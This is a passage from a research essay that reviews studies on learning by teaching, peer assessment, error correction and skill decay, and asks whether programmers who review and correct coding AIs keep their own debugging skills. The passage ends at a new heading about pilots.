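Koh, Lee and Lim (2018), in *The learning benefits of teaching*, tested this idea with 124 students who knew nothing about the Doppler effect. As Jarrett (2018) describes in *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective*, all the students studied a text for ten minutes, expecting to teach it without notes. They then spent five minutes in one of four ways:

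- giving a filmed lesson from memory
- giving a filmed lesson by reading a prepared script word for word
- writing down everything they could remember
- doing multiplication problems

A week later, the students took a surprise test on which they had to explain the main ideas. Those who had taught from memory outscored those who had done multiplication by 0.82 standard deviations. Those who had only written down what they remembered did just as well (0.91). Those who had taught by reading from the script scored about 0.6 standard deviations below both of these groups, so teaching without recalling had lost most of its benefit.

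The script group didn't have to compose their own explanations. They would have had to if they had been given only "teaching notes", as Fiorella's chapter describes. A programmer supervising an AI does something similar when she asks it to explain its own bug and pastes the answer in as her review comment.

Kobayashi (2022), in *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching*, doubts that recall alone explains why teaching helps people learn. Students who read a script aloud neither recall the material nor work out an explanation, so the experiment cannot show which omission reduced their learning. Other experiments have compared explaining with plain recall. Some found no significant difference, while in others explaining led to better results, by 0.36 to 1.10 standard deviations.

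Even when explaining produces more learning than recall alone, the reason is unclear, because psychologists disagree about why recall works. On one theory, recalling a fact strengthens memory of it by connecting it to related knowledge. Explaining could then help more just because it is a form of recall that makes more of these connections. On another theory, recalling a fact and elaborating on it have separate effects, so an advantage for explaining would show that something besides recall was helping.

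Kobayashi therefore proposes three other tests. If explaining works through recall, it should beat rereading whether people speak or write. It should also help more when the recall takes more effort. And among people who only recall the material, those who add their own examples and inferences should learn more, as is true among people who explain it. Results so far go against the first prediction, because spoken explanations have beaten rereading but written ones have not, even though recall seems to work equally well in speech and writing. Kobayashi knew of no direct evidence on the other two.

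An experiment published later that year bears on the retrieval account. Sibley, Fiorella and Lachner (2022), in *It's better when I see it*, had 108 university students study the human respiratory system, then either teach it with the material in front of them, teach it from memory, or study it again. Those who taught with the material remembered more than those who taught from memory, apparently because their explanations were richer and more complete. Teaching was no better than studying again. Recall may therefore help only when people can remember enough to explain. An expert discussing a familiar kind of fault usually can, so the retrieval account is more promising for her than for these students.

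The weak results for written explanations are a concern because many supervisors correct AI systems by typing in a messenger window. Lachner and colleagues suggest that people elaborate more when speaking because they feel more as though someone is listening. In one experiment they describe, researchers tried to produce that feeling in writing by having students explain in a messenger window that showed the recipient's profile picture and an opening question. These students used "I" and "you" more often than students who wrote in a plain text editor, but they learned no more.

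### Teaching an imagined pupil

People can learn from teaching an audience that doesn't exist, so a programmer may learn from explaining a fix even to an AI that will not retain it. Lachner and colleagues reviewed 25 articles on teaching imaginary or absent pupils. Many of the experiments found benefits, some found none, and a few found harm. In one experiment that found harm, students explained an electrical problem over a webcam to a real person who only listened. They later solved problems less well than students who had studied the same problem again. Students who explained it to a fictitious person did neither better nor worse than those who studied it again.

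Learners can also explain material to themselves, usually while studying it, which is called self-explanation. Lachner and colleagues describe an experiment on the workings of the eye in which self-explainers understood the material much better than students who taught it to a live pupil (by 1.13 standard deviations) or to a camera (by 1.64). The comparison was not quite fair, because the self-explainers explained as they read, while the others taught only afterwards and, as Kobayashi notes, had not known they would have to. In a later experiment that removed such differences, self-explanation still worked better than writing for an imaginary student, but only in a real course and not in the laboratory.

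So a programmer who works out privately why the AI's code fails may learn as much as one who writes down her reasoning for the AI. A written explanation also lets a colleague check the reasoning.

The benefit of teaching also seems to depend on what the person is learning. Most of the experiments in the review tested knowledge of concepts, such as how an engine works. Almost all of those that tested procedures, including electrical troubleshooting, golf putting and basketball free throws, found no benefit. The exception was an experiment on finding faults in circuits, where teaching helped students who began with little understanding of the concepts to solve new kinds of problems. Three later experiments with the same materials did not reproduce the benefit.

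Lachner and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that explaining helps people connect ideas, whereas a procedure becomes automatic through practice. They add that troubleshooting requires conceptual understanding as well as procedural skill. The same is true of debugging, so a programmer who explains faults might understand better how a system works without getting any faster at finding a fault in it.

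### Telling and building

People also learn different amounts from explaining because they explain in different ways. *Understanding Tutor Learning* (Roscoe and Chi, 2007) reviewed research on students who tutor other students and estimated that the tutors gained about 0.35 on average, which it calls "rather modest". Roscoe and Chi think the gain is small because even trained tutors mostly repeat what they know, which is called knowledge-telling. Jin and colleagues saw the same thing in lessons given to an AI pupil. Knowledge-building takes more work, because the tutor checks whether she understands the material, connects it to other things she knows, works out what it leaves unsaid, and corrects her own mistakes.

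For example, a programmer is telling what she already knows when she writes "check for an empty list first", as she has many times before. If she starts to explain why and realises she doesn't know what the function should return for an empty list, she has to build that knowledge.

Roscoe (2014), in *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching*, considers whether tutors keep restating what they know because they do not notice the gaps in their own understanding. A pupil can expose those gaps. Fiorella describes an experiment in which tutors did more knowledge-building when their pupils asked questions that required an inference. Walker, Rummel and Koedinger (2009) found that tutors also learned when they reflected on the steps a pupil took to solve a problem. A supervisor could learn from an AI's attempted solution in the same way, provided they follow the steps and don't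 just look at the result.

Results from schools suggest that the benefits to tutors may not keep accumulating. In an older meta-analysis that Roscoe and Chi summarise, tutors' advantage over students who did not tutor was 0.56 in programmes shorter than a month, 0.38 in programmes of one to five months, and 0.10 in longer ones. Roscoe and Chi suggest that tutors may benefit early and that the other students then catch up.

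These figures compare different programmes, so they don't show that individual tutors forgot what they had learned. Longer programmes may also have used broader tests that were less likely to detect a gain. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that an effect found in an hour-long experiment will continue through years of work. Roscoe and Chi also note that tutors may gain little from teaching material far below their own level. An expert who corrects an AI's routine errors is often teaching material of this kind.

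### The ICAP ranking

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) classifies how students engage with material as interactive, constructive, active or passive (ICAP), and predicts that learning increases from passive to interactive. A passive learner only takes material in, for example by listening. An active learner does something with it, such as underlining or summarising, but adds nothing. A constructive learner produces ideas that go beyond the material, as in self-explanation or knowledge-building. Interactive learners do this together, building on each other's contributions.

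The ranking can be applied to the AI's averaging function. Suppose the AI stops the function from crashing on an empty list by making it return zero. A shop's website uses the function to rank products by customer ratings, which run from one to five. A new product with no ratings now gets an average of zero and ranks below even the products that customers hated.

| Level | How the programmer handles the error | What she contributes |
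|---|---|---|
| Passive | Reads the AI's note that the function now handles empty lists, and accepts the change | Nothing |
| Active | Runs the tests the AI supplied, sees them pass, and copies its note into the project's records | Some work, but no new ideas |
| Constructive | Asks herself what the average of no ratings should be, sees what zero would do to the ranking, and writes that the function should return "no value" | A consequence the AI had missed, and a repair |
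| Interactive | Explains this to the AI, which points out that the page cannot sort a product with no value; she then proposes a separate list for unrated products | A design that builds on the AI's objection |

ICAP predicts that the programmer will learn more at each level than at the one before. The biggest practical difference is between the active and constructive levels. At the active level, she has run tests and updated the records, so she looks diligent, but she has not asked whether zero is the right answer. The AI's tests pass because they contain the same mistake as its code.

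One objection to ICAP is that it classifies people by what they appear to be doing. According to MIT's *ICAP Table* (2023), visible action does not map perfectly onto thinking, though it can be a practical approximation for teachers. Chi and Boucher (2023) themselves distinguish physical from cognitive engagement in *Applying the ICAP Framework to Improve Classroom Learning*. The approximation may be worse for supervisors of AI than for schoolchildren, because much of a supervisor's work is silent reading, which a log of clicks does not record.

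The interactive level is also hard to reach. Arizona State University's *ICAP Framework* cautions that group work is not automatically interactive. In a five-year project by Chi and colleagues (2018) to train schoolteachers to use ICAP, the teachers had difficulty getting students to engage interactively. A long conversation with an AI can fail in the same way if the AI supplies all the ideas and the person only agrees.

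The order ICAP predicts does not always hold. In the experiment on the eye, students who explained the material to themselves learned more than students who taught a live pupil, although a live pupil makes interactive learning possible. Defenders of ICAP can fairly reply that those tutors mostly summarised and so never became interactive. But this reply makes the ranking harder to test, because researchers must examine what people said before they can decide which level a lesson belonged to.

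ICAP was also designed for students learning new material, and it doesn't fit experts well. An expert's hundredth explanation of a familiar fix no longer counts as constructive, even if it helps the AI. Under the retrieval account, the explanation could still help her because she has to recall the fix, although recall tends to strengthen memory less when it takes little effort. Routine corrections might preserve a skill if recall is enough, but if fresh reasoning is needed, she has to work on faults she has not seen before.

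## Does correcting or grading someone else's work teach the person who does it?

People who supervise AI mostly judge finished work, which makes them more like students marking one another's essays than like tutors. Education researchers call this kind of marking peer assessment. A programmer who reviews an AI's code is in the marker's position, so the relevant evidence is about what the marker learns.

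Peer assessment helps students on average. Clearing House Unterricht's *When students assess each other* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Double and colleagues (2020), in which students who took part outscored students who had no assessment by 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was about the same in writing (0.30) as in other subjects (0.31), which is reassuring because many experiments on markers use essays. But students in peer assessment usually both give and receive feedback, so the overall figure does not show how much the marking itself contributed.

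In *To give is better than to receive*, Lundstrom and Baker (2009) studied 91 students in nine classes at an English-language institute. Some only reviewed papers, while others only received reviews. The reviewers' own writing improved more.

Reviewers also have to read the papers, and they might learn just from reading. Cho and MacArthur (cited in Wu and Schunn, 2021) tested this by randomly assigning 61 undergraduates to rate and comment on other students' papers, to only read the same papers, or to do neither. Everyone then wrote a paper of the same kind on a different topic. The reviewers wrote significantly better papers than either of the other groups, so judging the papers taught them something that reading did not. Because the reviewers gave both ratings and comments, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

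### Grades and comments

Unlike giving a grade, writing a comment requires putting a strength or fault into words. In *Online peer assessment*, Lu and Law (2011) compared grading and commenting among 181 pupils aged 13 and 14 at a Hong Kong school. During a six-week project, the pupils could grade one another's drafts against their teachers' criteria and add comments. The average pupil gave about 14 grades, pointed out about six problems and made one suggestion.

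Pupils who pointed out more problems in others' work, or made more suggestions, tended to get higher marks from the teacher for their own projects, even after Lu and Law adjusted for earlier marks. Other things being equal, pupils one standard deviation above average on either measure scored 0.2 standard deviations higher. The number of grades that pupils gave did not predict their own marks.

These are only correlations. Pupils chose whether to comment, and keen pupils may both comment more and work harder on their own projects. Ability also plays a part, since pupils with better earlier marks in humanities pointed out more problems (a correlation of 0.42). Yalch, Vitale and Ford (2019) similarly found that, among 59 psychology undergraduates, those who were more critical of their classmates' writing got higher grades for their own. The link remained after adjusting for earlier grades, but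 it may exist because students who are good at spotting faults are also good at avoiding them.

In *The Effects of Feedback Elaboration on the Giver of Feedback*, Wooley, Was and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 55 university students to either rate classmates' papers or rate and comment on them, to test whether commenting causes learning. Each student reviewed five or six papers before writing their own, rating flow, logic and insight on seven-point scales. About half also wrote comments, while the others had to type "blank" into the comment box. Three experts then marked the students' own first drafts. The students who had commented averaged 54.8 out of 100 and those who had only rated averaged 39.6, a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations.

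That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that commenting raised scores by 15 points. Another 59 students, who wrote their papers before reviewing any, averaged 48.5. The commenters did about six points better than this group, which could easily be chance in groups this small, and the raters did about nine points worse. Rating a few papers probably doesn't make someone a worse writer, but students who had to type "blank" may have concluded that nobody wanted their opinion and put less effort into the whole assignment. The experiment is good evidence that commenting is better for the reviewer than rating alone, but weaker evidence that it is better than not reviewing at all.

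The meta-analysis provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Written peer assessment had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.20 for other forms, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference also includes any benefit students got from receiving written comments.

Someone who gives an AI's answers a mark out of five is doing what Wooley's rating-only group did. Writing a critique as well would probably help her learn, depending on what she wrote. A programmer, for example, can write "nice clean structure" under a change without looking for faults. Patchan and Schunn (2015) coded the comments of 186 psychology students and found that weaker reviewers gave as much feedback as stronger ones, but more of it was praise.

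Studies disagree on whether people learn from praising other people's work. Lu and Law describe a study by Cho and Cho in which university students who made more positive comments on classmates' physics reports improved their own drafts more. But that study counted praise together with comments on the content, whereas Lu and Law counted praise separately and found that giving it did not predict a pupil's mark.

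Lu and Law's results provide little evidence on whether a judge should also give reasons. The number of explanations did not predict marks, but there was only about one explanation for every two pupils, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit.

### Choosing the better of two

Schools and universities use a method called comparative judgment, which closely resembles the pairwise choices that developers use to train models. A judge compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. Software then converts many such choices into a score for each piece, often with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies RLHF. The method began as a way for examiners to mark work reliably. Some teachers now have students judge work this way before attempting a task themselves. *Investigating the Impacts of Differentiated Stimulus Materials* (Bartholomew, Yauney and colleagues, 2024)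 calls this "learning by evaluating".

The best evidence that choosing can teach comes from an earlier experiment by members of the same group, with 550 undergraduates on an introductory design course. Students in randomly assigned sections spent 20 minutes comparing pairs of "point of view" statements, which define the problem a design is meant to solve, and picking the better one in each pair. According to RM, which supplied the software, the control group spent that time sharing their own work with classmates and taking part in a teacher-led discussion. All the students then wrote their own statements. Instructors judged the statements by students who had compared pairs to be significantly better, although the researchers cautioned that these statements were not necessarily good.

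This was a demanding test, because people also learn by discussing work with classmates and a teacher. But the students left comments as they made their choices, rather than only clicking.

In the 2024 study, Bartholomew and colleagues randomly assigned 468 students to three groups that compared examples of differing quality before doing the task. The groups' own work did not differ significantly. Because all three groups made choices, this result does not show whether choosing helped them.

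In *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 40 business students in Belgium to spend half an hour either picking the better of two essays or scoring essays one at a time on four criteria. Each student then wrote an essay. The students who had picked the better essay scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on their own, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bouwer and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 98 students in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. Palisse, King and MacLean (2023), in *Does comparative judgement reduce students' perceived cognitive load when evaluating mathematics solutions?*, report that later studies of similar design did not reproduce the advantage.

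Choosing between essays did change what the students noticed. When students who compared essays criticised one, they mentioned content or structure in 76 per cent of cases and grammar in 13 per cent. For students who scored essays, the figures were 57 and 32 per cent. The list of criteria seems to have drawn attention to small faults, while choosing the better essay seems to have made students consider each one as a whole. A programmer comparing two designs for the same feature might likewise think more about the design than if she were filling in a checklist.

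Comparing examples can also help people recognise what matters in them. Bouwer and colleagues describe an experiment in which business students who compared two negotiation scenarios were more than twice as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations as students who analysed the scenarios separately. In another, medical students who compared images of diseases with normal images did better on a later test of visual diagnosis than students who studied only images of diseases. Reading scans is a skill that doctors who supervise AI need to keep. But a dissertation on how children learn decimals, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, found that comparing wrong examples directly with right ones was no better than studying them one after the other, and in one case was worse for some students.

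Choosing may therefore teach something, but people who choose between AI answers have less favourable conditions for learning than these students did. The design and business students were about to do the task themselves, which gave them a reason to work out what made an example good. They also saw work that ranged from poor to excellent, whereas two answers from the same model may differ only in wording.

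The business students took nearly three minutes over each pair. Someone who clicks on the tidier-looking answer after a few seconds does little of the comparison that might have taught them something. Even the careful students missed having feedback on whether they had chosen correctly, which Bainbridge thought a skill needs.

### Finding and fixing errors

Someone who corrects work has to produce part of the right answer. Psychologists study this with "erroneous examples", which are step-by-step solutions that contain a mistake. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (2014), Adams, McLaren and colleagues gave 208 middle-school pupils decimal problems. One group solved the problems, and the software told them whether they were right. The other group identified, explained and corrected errors in a fictional student's solutions. The two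 groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but the group that had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on a later one.

McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the experiment with 390 pupils in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*. Again the groups did not differ at first, but a week later the pupils who had corrected errors had gained more, this time by 0.33 standard deviations. Both groups had to explain their answers and received feedback, so neither the explaining nor the feedback can account for the difference.

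Of the research on judging other people's work, this is the most encouraging for the claim that correcting AI preserves skill. The pupils who corrected errors did at least as well as pupils who did the whole task themselves. If the same were true of experts, a programmer could stop writing code and keep her skill by fixing the AI's. The advantage appeared only after a delay, which is also promising because people who supervise AI need to retain their knowledge for a long time. But the delay was only a week, which is short compared with a career, and the pupils were still learning decimals rather than maintaining a skill they already had.

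McLaren and colleagues explain the delay by noting that harder tasks often produce longer-lasting learning. Their pupils liked the erroneous examples less than ordinary problems and found the software harder to use. A later study, *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019), found that erroneous examples led to more confusion and better delayed results, but that the confusion itself did not help. Making code review tools more frustrating would therefore not be enough to protect programmers' skills.

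In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, however, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no benefit from adding erroneous examples to undergraduates' practice with fractions. Correcting errors may be a good substitute for solving problems but add little for people who are already solving them. If so, correcting an AI would most help programmers who no longer write much code themselves.

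People can learn only from the errors they find. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, randomly assigned 128 novice programmers to examples with or without syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and with or without semantic errors, where valid code does the wrong thing. The novices found and fixed many of the syntax errors, and learned more as a result. They rarely noticed the semantic errors, and these had no effect on their learning.

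This is a problem for novices who supervise AI, because ordinary programming tools catch most syntax errors automatically and the faults left for a human reviewer are mainly semantic. One example is the averaging function that gives unrated products a score of zero. It runs without an error message, so a novice who accepts it gets no sign that she has missed something.

In an experiment on probability problems, Große and Renkl (2007) found that students who knew little about the subject benefited less from having to find errors than students who knew more. Novices may therefore need someone to point out the error before they can learn from fixing it.

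The pupils in the decimal experiments had this kind of help. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* explains that in the 2014 experiment, the software presented each answer as wrong before pupils tried to fix it. Similarly, a programmer who has to find out why a test failed already knows that something is wrong. When she reviews an ordinary change, she does not know whether it contains an error, and if most changes are sound, she may stop looking for one.

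### From classmates' work to AI output

These experiments do not show which kind of feedback teaches the most, because each compared the judges with people doing something different.

| Act | Closest feedback on AI output | Compared with | Result for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | A star rating | Grading and also commenting, by Wooley and colleagues | Much worse essays |
| Choosing | Picking the better of two answers | Discussing work with classmates and a teacher, in the 550-student experiment | Better design statements |
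| Grading and commenting | A rating with a written critique | Reading the same papers, by Cho and MacArthur | Better papers |
| Correcting, with an explanation | Active correction with a reason | Solving the same problems, by McLaren and colleagues | No difference at first, better a week later |

Correcting was compared with solving problems, which is itself good practice, so it had the most demanding comparison. Students who only graded did badly, but only one of these experiments tested grading alone, and its students may have had other reasons to lose interest. None of these experiments included a group that simply approved work. The closest was the group in Cho and MacArthur's study that read the papers without judging them, which learned less than the reviewers. But those readers were still acquiring the skill, so the result does not show that passive approval erodes a skill someone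 already has.

The judges were all students, and most of the work they judged was written by people at about their own level or made to contain common mistakes. A student who finds a muddled paragraph in a classmate's essay may realise that she makes the same mistake, but an expert reading an AI's code is less likely to recognise her own mistakes in it.

Patchan and Schunn point out that the amount of practice reviewing provides also depends on the reviewer's ability and the quality of the text. As coding AIs improve, a programmer reviewing their code will find fewer faults, and the remaining ones will tend to be harder to spot. She might still learn from reading good code, as students do from good examples, but she would then be learning from the AI rather than by correcting it.

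Students also reviewed only a handful of papers, and most soon had to produce similar work themselves. Someone supervising an AI may make hundreds of judgments without ever doing the task. Bouwer and colleagues knew of no research on how the number of peer assessments over a whole course of study affects students' performance, so it is unclear whether people learn as much from later reviews as from the first few.

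## Does teaching keep up a skill that a person already has?

Nearly all the experiments on teaching and marking tested people who were learning a skill, whereas an experienced programmer who supervises an AI needs to keep one. Testing whether teaching preserves a skill requires a different experimental design.

In a study of retention, everyone can do the task at the start. Teaching preserves the skill if the people who teach stay level while those who neither teach nor practise get worse. If the second group doesn't get worse, a level score among the teachers may only mean that the skill would have survived anyway.

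The findings about learning might carry over to skills a person already has, for two reasons. If explaining helps because it is a form of retrieval practice, it could strengthen old memories as well as new ones. People can also keep up a skill by going through it in their heads. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) describes a meta-analysis by Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994), which found that such mental practice helped people retain both physical and cognitive tasks, especially cognitive ones. A programmer who explains why a function fails is going through part of debugging in her head. Whether that is enough to keep up the skill depends on how fast it would otherwise fade and how much of it she uses when explaining.

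### How fast skills fade

Arthur and colleagues combined 178 results, covering 8,719 people who had learned a task, been tested, gone without practice and been tested again. On average, their scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, later repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for skills that involve movement, such as riding a motorcycle or inserting a breathing tube. The table shows the average change in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets. Tatel's figures are for tasks scored on accuracy.

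| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, skills involving movement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | +0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
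| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Longer gaps were only loosely associated with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.51 across Arthur's eight intervals. People even appear to have lost more after ten days than after a year. This is because each row comes from different studies of different tasks, and some rows have very few results. The losses after long gaps are still large. A drop of 1.27 standard deviations would take an average trainee to about the 10th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

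With newer studies added, Tatel estimated that people lose a further 0.08 standard deviations a month on accuracy and 0.06 on speed. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which reports a version of the same analysis, estimates that people who stop practising lose half of what they gained from training in about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. The decline looks milder in studies of workplace training. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap in practice.

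The kind of task matters too. In Arthur's data, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 on physical ones. They lost 1.00 on tasks scored on accuracy and only 0.32 on tasks scored on speed. Debugging belongs with the skills that faded more, because it is a cognitive task and is judged on accuracy: a programmer either finds the bug or doesn't. However, these comparisons combine results from gaps in practice of every length, and Arthur and colleagues had too few results to separate the effects of different task characteristics.

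An experienced programmer would probably lose her skill more slowly than these figures suggest. About 88 per cent of Arthur's original data came from laboratory studies, and in many studies training stopped as soon as people had done the task once without a mistake, whereas experts have practised far beyond that point. Arthur and colleagues describe research by Bahrick (1979) in which people with earlier training retained more than people without it who had scored just as well at the end of the new training.

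The figures also come from people who had stopped practicing altogether. Arthur and colleagues even excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally, because they counted that as practice. Someone who supervises a coding AI still reads code every day, just as pilots and endoscopists still do part of their work alongside automation. Her skill may therefore depend on what she does with the code.

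### Practising the right thing

According to the principle of transfer-appropriate processing, practice helps to the extent that it uses the same mental operations as the later test. In the classic demonstration, by Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977), people studied words by thinking about either their meaning or what they rhymed with. Thinking about meaning usually makes words more memorable, but the people who had thought about rhymes did better when the later test was about rhymes, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on *Transfer-appropriate processing*. Similarly, McDaniel, Friedman and Bourne found in *Remembering the levels of information in words* that attending to meaning helped people recall words and recognise them by ear, but they did worse on a test of how the words had looked.

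These experiments concerned memory for words, so applying them to a programmer is an inference. To explain why a function fails, she has to remember how the programming language behaves, trace what the code does with an awkward input, and compare that with what it should do. She would need to do the same things to find a bug without the AI. Explaining faults should therefore help preserve her grasp of concepts and her ability to diagnose bugs, as long as she makes the diagnosis herself rather than taking it from the AI's notes.

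Teaching should do less for fluent execution, just as it rarely helped people learn procedures, because describing a repair is not practice in writing one. Tatel makes a similar point about movement, that someone may recite a procedure accurately and still be unable to carry it out. A flight instructor who mostly watches students land practises recognising a bad approach, which is only part of landing an aeroplane.

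Reviewing changes may give the programmer only partial practice even in diagnosis. The code she reviews is in front of her and may be twenty lines long, whereas when a program fails a year later, she may have only a customer's complaint, and the fault could be anywhere. Reviewing therefore gives her practice in judging suspect code but not in finding it. Her colleague who clicks "accept" gets practice in skimming code to see whether it looks right, which overlaps with debugging even less.

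### Teachers who also practise

There is little direct evidence from people who teach what they already know. On balance, teaching seems to preserve some of the skills they teach, but not reliably, and it does not seem to preserve their other skills. This limits, but does not contradict, the inference that if teaching helps people gain a skill, it also helps them keep one.

Comparisons between teachers and their colleagues are hard to interpret because of selection. Hospitals, universities and companies tend to choose good practitioners as teachers, and people who enjoy a subject volunteer to teach it. Teachers could therefore outperform their colleagues even if teaching did nothing to maintain their skill.

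Feldon, Peugh and colleagues (2011), in *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*, measured the research skills of 95 science and engineering students twice. The students, all in their first three years of graduate school, wrote a research proposal in the autumn and revised it by late spring. During the year, 49 of them both taught and did research, while the other 46 only did research. At least two raters scored each proposal on ten skills.

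The students who taught improved more on two of the ten scores, those for framing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. Feldon and colleagues report two estimates of each advantage, 0.40 and 0.58 standard deviations for hypotheses and 0.48 and 0.63 for design. They did not randomly assign students to teach, but they adjusted for earlier research experience, scientific reasoning and the quality of the first proposal. A general improvement in writing would not explain the result, because it would have raised the other scores too.

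Their explanation is encouraging for people who supervise AI. A research assistant often works on a few similar projects whose questions and methods someone else has chosen, while a teacher whose students design their own investigations has to think through many different problems. A programmer who reviews an AI's work may likewise see a wider range of problems than if she wrote all the code herself.

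But these students were still learning research skills, and those who taught were also doing research. The study therefore compares practice plus teaching with practice alone. The programmer's situation is less favourable because supervising the AI replaces writing code.

In *Learning by teaching basic life support*, Veloso, Pereira and colleagues (2019) come closer to testing whether teaching can replace practice. They trained 92 Brazilian medical students in resuscitation and tested them on a mannequin. About a month later, 53 of the students taught the techniques to health workers and other local people. The other 39 had prepared posters and booklets but had not yet taught when they took the second test. Neither group had any other contact with the subject between the tests.

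Between the first test and the second, two to two and a half months later, the students who had taught improved from 13.3 to 15.3 points out of 17, while the others stayed at 14.4. Because the students who had not taught lost nothing, the result shows a gain from teaching but does not show that teaching prevents loss. Two months may have been too short for the skill to fade, but it clearly does fade over longer periods. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

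The gain is a little uncertain because Veloso and colleagues assigned whole classes to the two groups without randomizing, and the students who taught had started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve. They also taught with mannequins. Demonstrating chest compressions means doing them, whereas a programmer can explain a repair without making it.

### Years of teaching

Arzi and White (2008), in *Change in teachers' knowledge of subject matter*, studied schoolteachers over a much longer period, interviewing Australian science teachers repeatedly from their training through 17 years of work. The teachers forgot details they did not use, but their understanding of how the subject fits together improved. The curriculum they had to teach influenced their knowledge most.

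Transfer-appropriate processing would predict this result. Teaching maintained the knowledge that lessons required, but the rest faded, even in people who explained science for a living. When a programmer corrects an AI, its mistakes determine what she explains, as the curriculum does for a teacher. If the AI never makes errors in handling simultaneous requests, for example, she won't need to explain them, and that knowledge may fade even though she corrects the AI every day.

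Teaching a topic may not be enough to maintain knowledge of it, either. Nixon, Smith and Sudweeks (2019), in *Elementary teachers' science subject matter knowledge across the teacher career cycle*, tested 439 fifth- and sixth-grade teachers and 169 trainees on the science taught in those grades. The grade teachers were assigned to affected how well they knew its topics, and teachers with experience teaching a topic tended to know it better. Yet late-career teachers scored lower, even on topics they were responsible for teaching. Nixon and colleagues compared different people at each career stage, so the late-career teachers may have forgotten some science or may never have learned as much of it.

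In *Reflection time and valuing science*, Nixon and Bennion (2025) followed trainee teachers through their final school placement. Trainees who had time to think about the science learned more of it, but the amount of time they spent teaching the topics made no difference. They seem to have gained from working on the subject rather than from teaching it, which is consistent with the finding that tutors learned little from repeating what they knew.

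People who regularly teach a practical skill can still perform it poorly. For *Basic life support skills can be improved among certified basic life support instructors*, Stærk, Vammen and colleagues (2021) asked 125 certified instructors in Denmark to demonstrate resuscitation on a manikin, as they would in class. The instructors taught a median of 14 courses a year. Of their chest compressions, 22 per cent were between the recommended 50 and 60 millimetres deep, and 72 per cent were too deep. Three-quarters of the instructors put the left pad of the defibrillator in the wrong place.

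The instructors' knowledge was uneven as well. All of them knew how many compressions and breaths to give, and 87 per cent could state the correct depth, although few of their compressions reached it. Only 58 per cent could say how to diagnose a cardiac arrest, even though they were supposed to explain this in every course, and explaining ought to preserve that kind of knowledge.

Stærk and colleagues had no earlier measurements and no comparison group, so the instructors may never have been any better, and people who don't teach may be worse. But the participants were certified volunteers recruited at instructors' meetings, who should have done better than instructors in general. If teaching maintains technique, the instructors who teach most should also do best. Stærk and colleagues split them into four groups by the number of courses they taught and found no difference between the groups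 in compressions, pad placement or knowledge. With about 31 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit but probably not a large one.

A lack of feedback might explain the poor compressions. An instructor who presses too deep while teaching has nobody to correct her, and the next course gives her more practice at the same error. She may not notice it herself, either. *Assessment of BLS skills* (2008) notes earlier research suggesting that instructors do not judge learners' compressions accurately enough for a valid assessment. Transfer-appropriate processing does not explain the poor compressions, since demonstrating a compression uses the same movements as giving one.

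Few of the instructors noticed a problem. Before the test, 99 per cent agreed that they could give effective compressions. Stærk and colleagues then sent each instructor a report on their performance, and 97 per cent of those who replied still agreed. An expert who explains her field every day may feel equally sure that she has kept up her skills.

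## Do professionals lose skill when they watch automation work?

Researchers have tested how pilots and doctors who work with automation perform without it. These experts are in much the same position as the programmer.

A poor result on such a test does not always mean that someone has lost a skill. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish lost competence from two failures that look like it. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person loses track of what the automation is doing. Gan and Gan cite Endsley and Kiris (1995) among the work that distinguishes awareness of the current situation from practised skill. Suppose a coding AI goes offline halfway through a change and the programmer supervising it cannot finish the job. She may only have stopped following what it was doing, in which case she could finish after an hour spent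 reading the changes.

Or she may have let a bug through earlier because the AI reported that everything was fine. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag. It affects experts too. Gan and Gan note that training and instructions have not prevented it. But she might still find the same bug without a report to rely on.

A programmer has lost competence only if, with enough time and information and without advice, she still can't find a bug that she would have found a year ago. In that case she needs practice. NASA slides on airline accidents similarly list atrophied skills separately from lost awareness, and give the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 as an example of lost awareness.

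### What pilots kept and what they lost

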